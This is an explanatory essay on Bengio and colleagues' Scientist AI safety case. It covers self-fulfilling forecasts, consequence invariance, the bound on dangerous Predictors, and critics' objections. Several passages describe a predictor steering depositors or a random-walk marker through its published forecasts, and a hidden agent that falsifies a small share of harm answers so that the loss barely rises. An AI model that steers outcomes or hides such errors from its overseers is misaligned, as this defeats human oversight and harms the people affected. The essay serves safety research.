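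In this question, the forecast is an intervention, meaning that it is set from outside rather than observed. An observed forecast is evidence, so if we learn that a competent analyst forecast failure, we should suspect that the bank had bad loans last month. Supposing that someone publishes 0.9 changes how depositors react but not last month's loans. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that a supposed forecast change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past.

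After training, the code around the Predictor looks for a forecast that remains correct once people have read it:

$$q = Q(\text{failure} \mid \text{someone publishes } q)$$

Both 0.05 and 0.9 satisfy this equation for the bank. The code must choose between them by an audited criterion, which may favor the forecast with the lower predicted harm. This system also steers the depositors, but openly.

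Some forecasts make themselves wrong by changing what people do. Suppose that a forecast of one half or more prompts a regulator to rescue a bank, which reduces the probability of failure to 0.05, while a lower forecast leaves it at 0.9. No forecast then matches the probability that results from it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the code can then pick the forecast that comes closest to matching. Here that is a number just below one half, which misses the resulting probability by about 0.40, whereas one half misses it by 0.45. The code would therefore pick a forecast after which nobody rescues the bank. The search for consistency would not prevent this choice, though a separate rule about harm could.

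Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of such hypothetical questions an open problem. Once the bank has survived a published forecast of 0.05, no one can observe what a forecast of 0.9 would have done. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. The Predictor could learn the general idea from these examples, but it is unlikely to learn how millions of depositors behave in a panic.

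### Consequence invariance and the random walk

Consequence invariance, in its practical form, is a rule that forbids any training signal that rewards, penalizes or selects a Predictor for the consequences of publishing its answers. It also forbids developers from choosing among saved versions based on their success after release. The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers.

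The data for a future Predictor may include later records of what happened to the banks as ordinary evidence. But developers must not let the results of deployment influence which future Predictors they select. Companies may find this rule hard to follow, since a developer wants to know which of its forecasting systems has the best record and to build the next one the same way.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every exchange of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, provided the questions are changed to match. The exact posterior has this property. They argue that an objective that rewards a particular outcome lacks it, because exchanging that outcome with an equally probable one would reverse which predictor scores higher.

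In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. Before each step, a predictor publishes the probability that the marker will move right. If the published number is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore perfectly accurate, so accuracy can't distinguish a neutral predictor from one that steers the marker. A predictor could steer the marker to 5 by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker is left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it is right of 5.

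Now exchange left and right. If the prior gives both versions of the future the same probability, a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{right} \mid -z)$$

where $z$ is the marker's position. Let $b(z) = Q(\text{right} \mid z) - 1/2$ be the push to the right. The equation then says that $b(-z) = -b(z)$, so there is no push at 0, and the pushes at 3 and −3 are equal and opposite. A predictor that steers toward 5 has to push right from both 3 and −3, so it can't be consequence-invariant.

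A predictor could still steer the marker toward 0, because the mirror image of a push toward 0 is also a push toward 0. It could also pull the marker toward 5 when the marker is right of 0 and toward −5 when the marker is left of 0. Bengio and colleagues mention the first limit and note that the result depends on giving all possible published forecasts equal prior probability. They add that the protection is stronger or weaker depending on how many such symmetries the system's questions can express, but they don't analyze this dependence.

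The bank's failure and survival have different probabilities and different effects on everything that follows. Exchanging them would change the prior, so this kind of symmetry probably gives the depositors little protection. They have to rely on the practical ban on training signals from outcomes. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the ban and the mathematical property for later work, and admit that the property is hard to test from a system's behavior.

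### The bound on dangerous Predictors

A training process with no preference for harmful outcomes might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Theorem 5.26 of the 2026 paper limits the probability of this:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here, a Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with its guardrail in place would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a fixed amount, compared with using a system that never answers.

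Bengio and colleagues define the two terms by sorting all possible Predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, then the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

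Given these premises, the proof is simple algebra. In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all bands can't be larger. The theorem requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, which is a very weak condition. If one random Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made every Predictor dangerous, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be a billion, and the theorem would show only that the probability is at most 1, which is true of any probability. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if separate arguments show that both $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small.

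Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many of them, but it could not confirm the claim. Randomly drawn networks almost never predict well, so sampling them would reveal very little about the bands where a finished Predictor would be. The paper mentions special sampling methods from physics and statistics that might reach those bands.

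The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't use $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computation the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior with its guardrail is safe, the trained system becomes safe too. But every real training run stops before that limit, and the theorem is meant to cover the imperfect Predictors that result.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small relies on serious harm requiring many coordinated errors. In his 2025 talk, Bengio put it geometrically, arguing that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of all predictors. The 2026 paper illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, which makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given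 error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure itself depends entirely on that assumption. If a single internal variable causes all 10,000 errors in one network in a million, then at least one network in a million makes them all, however many errors there are. A weaker connection between errors has a similar effect. If each error raises the probability of the next to 99.9%, about one network in two million makes them all.

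Compact causes of this kind exist in real networks, such as the single features that made models broadly misaligned. Those networks learned from raw human text. A Predictor trained instead on attributed records might not answer in character, but one of its models of dishonest people might still influence its estimates of harm.

The common cause could also be a simple defect rather than a character. The guardrail compares the harm expected from sending a reply with the harm expected from withholding it, so a network that ignored whether the reply was sent would find no difference and approve every reply. Networks that have barely begun training may well have this defect. Since $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the *largest* fraction in any band, a single band full of such networks could make the bound useless, even if nobody would ever deploy them. An appendix to the paper gives a sharper version of the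 bound that treats each band separately and so largely avoids this problem.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden agent in the network couldn't pass information from one question to the next, because the Predictor keeps no memory between them. This prevents some plans, but a fixed rule in the network's weights can produce the same error 10,000 times without memory. Bengio and colleagues also expect a hidden agent either to show up in the Explainer's statements or to make the Predictor's answers inconsistent, which would increase the loss.

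The increase in loss depends on how often training tests the relevant answers. The paper requires that questions about harm get at least a minimum weight in training. Suppose this weight is 1%, the hidden agent falsifies one in 1,000 of those answers, and each false answer adds 2 nats to the loss on its question. The average loss then rises by only 0.00002 nats, which would be hard to notice in a network with many other imperfections.

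I think Bengio and colleagues' best reply is that training would never reward a Predictor for letting the harm happen. The models with emergent misalignment had learned from thousands of bad replies, whereas dangerous Predictors would become more common only if danger happened to be connected to something training does reward, such as accuracy. Comparing networks with the same loss also helps, because a random network that predicted equally well would presumably need similar models of people. To test this, Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether quantities available during training, such as gradients, predict which networks in a band belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group.

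### Flat directions of the loss

The appendix replaces the assumption of independent errors with a geometric one. It represents a Predictor's deviation from the posterior as a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, of which $m$ are relevant to the harm. In the simplest case all directions are equally likely, and on average a fraction $m/d$ of the deviation, measured by its squared length, falls in the harmful dimensions. The probability that this fraction reaches some higher value $v$ is at most

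$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v \ln\frac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right]$$

The table applies this bound to invented cases in which a Predictor is dangerous if half of its deviation is in harmful dimensions.

| Dimensions $d$ | Harmful dimensions $m$ | Largest possible share of dangerous Predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about $10^{-350{,}000}$ |
| 10,000 | 100 | about $10^{-3{,}500}$ |
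| 100 | 1 | about $10^{-35}$ |
| 10 | 1 | about 8% |

Bengio and colleagues take $d$ to be roughly the number of possible questions, which is astronomically large. But a network computes all its answers from the same weights, so the answers don't vary independently. If most of the variation among networks with similar losses lies in a few directions that each change many answers, the effective number of dimensions could be much smaller. The last row shows how quickly the protection can then disappear.

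Bengio and colleagues concede a closely related point about flat directions, which are changes to a Predictor that hardly affect its loss. A band contains a large volume of Predictors that differ along these directions. If harmful errors lie along them, dangerous Predictors may be much more common than the simple case suggests, and Bengio and colleagues say the exponent in their bound can then collapse. They expect the opposite where danger requires errors that the loss penalizes heavily. Flat directions seem likely to me where dangers are rare, because few records bear on those dangers and mistakes about them therefore add little to the training loss. The required weight on questions about harm counteracts this only if those questions include the relevant dangers.

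### Doubts about building and using it

In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the mathematics gave conditions under which there is a "vanishingly small probability" that the AI causes harm because of goals of its own. That fairly describes what he hopes the theorem will deliver, but the claim depends on the two numbers that nobody can compute. In the same interview, he said he had come to think catastrophic misuse and concentration of power may be more likely than accidental loss of control, partly because he now saw a way to avoid losing control.

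*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which appeared before the formal safety case, argues that the design would have the same kinds of alignment failure as AI agents. It also expresses doubt that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 paper partly answers this second criticism by having the Predictor treat its own published answers as events with consequences. The Predictor therefore has to model part of its own role in the world, and its safety depends on training never selecting it for the effects of those answers. This claim is more precise than saying that the Predictor lacks self-knowledge, and easier to check in the training code.

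Wiblin reports that other critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and expect it to arrive too late to matter. A full-scale version would cost billions of dollars, and companies want agents that act, not systems that only estimate probabilities. In response, Bengio proposes building an agent from the Predictor by asking it how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely. He told Wiblin that modified training could give such an agent the same kind of guarantee, but the paper that followed in July leaves agent safety for future work. The paper also warns that training the Predictor itself through interaction and feedback on results would bring back the selection pressure its designers want to exclude.
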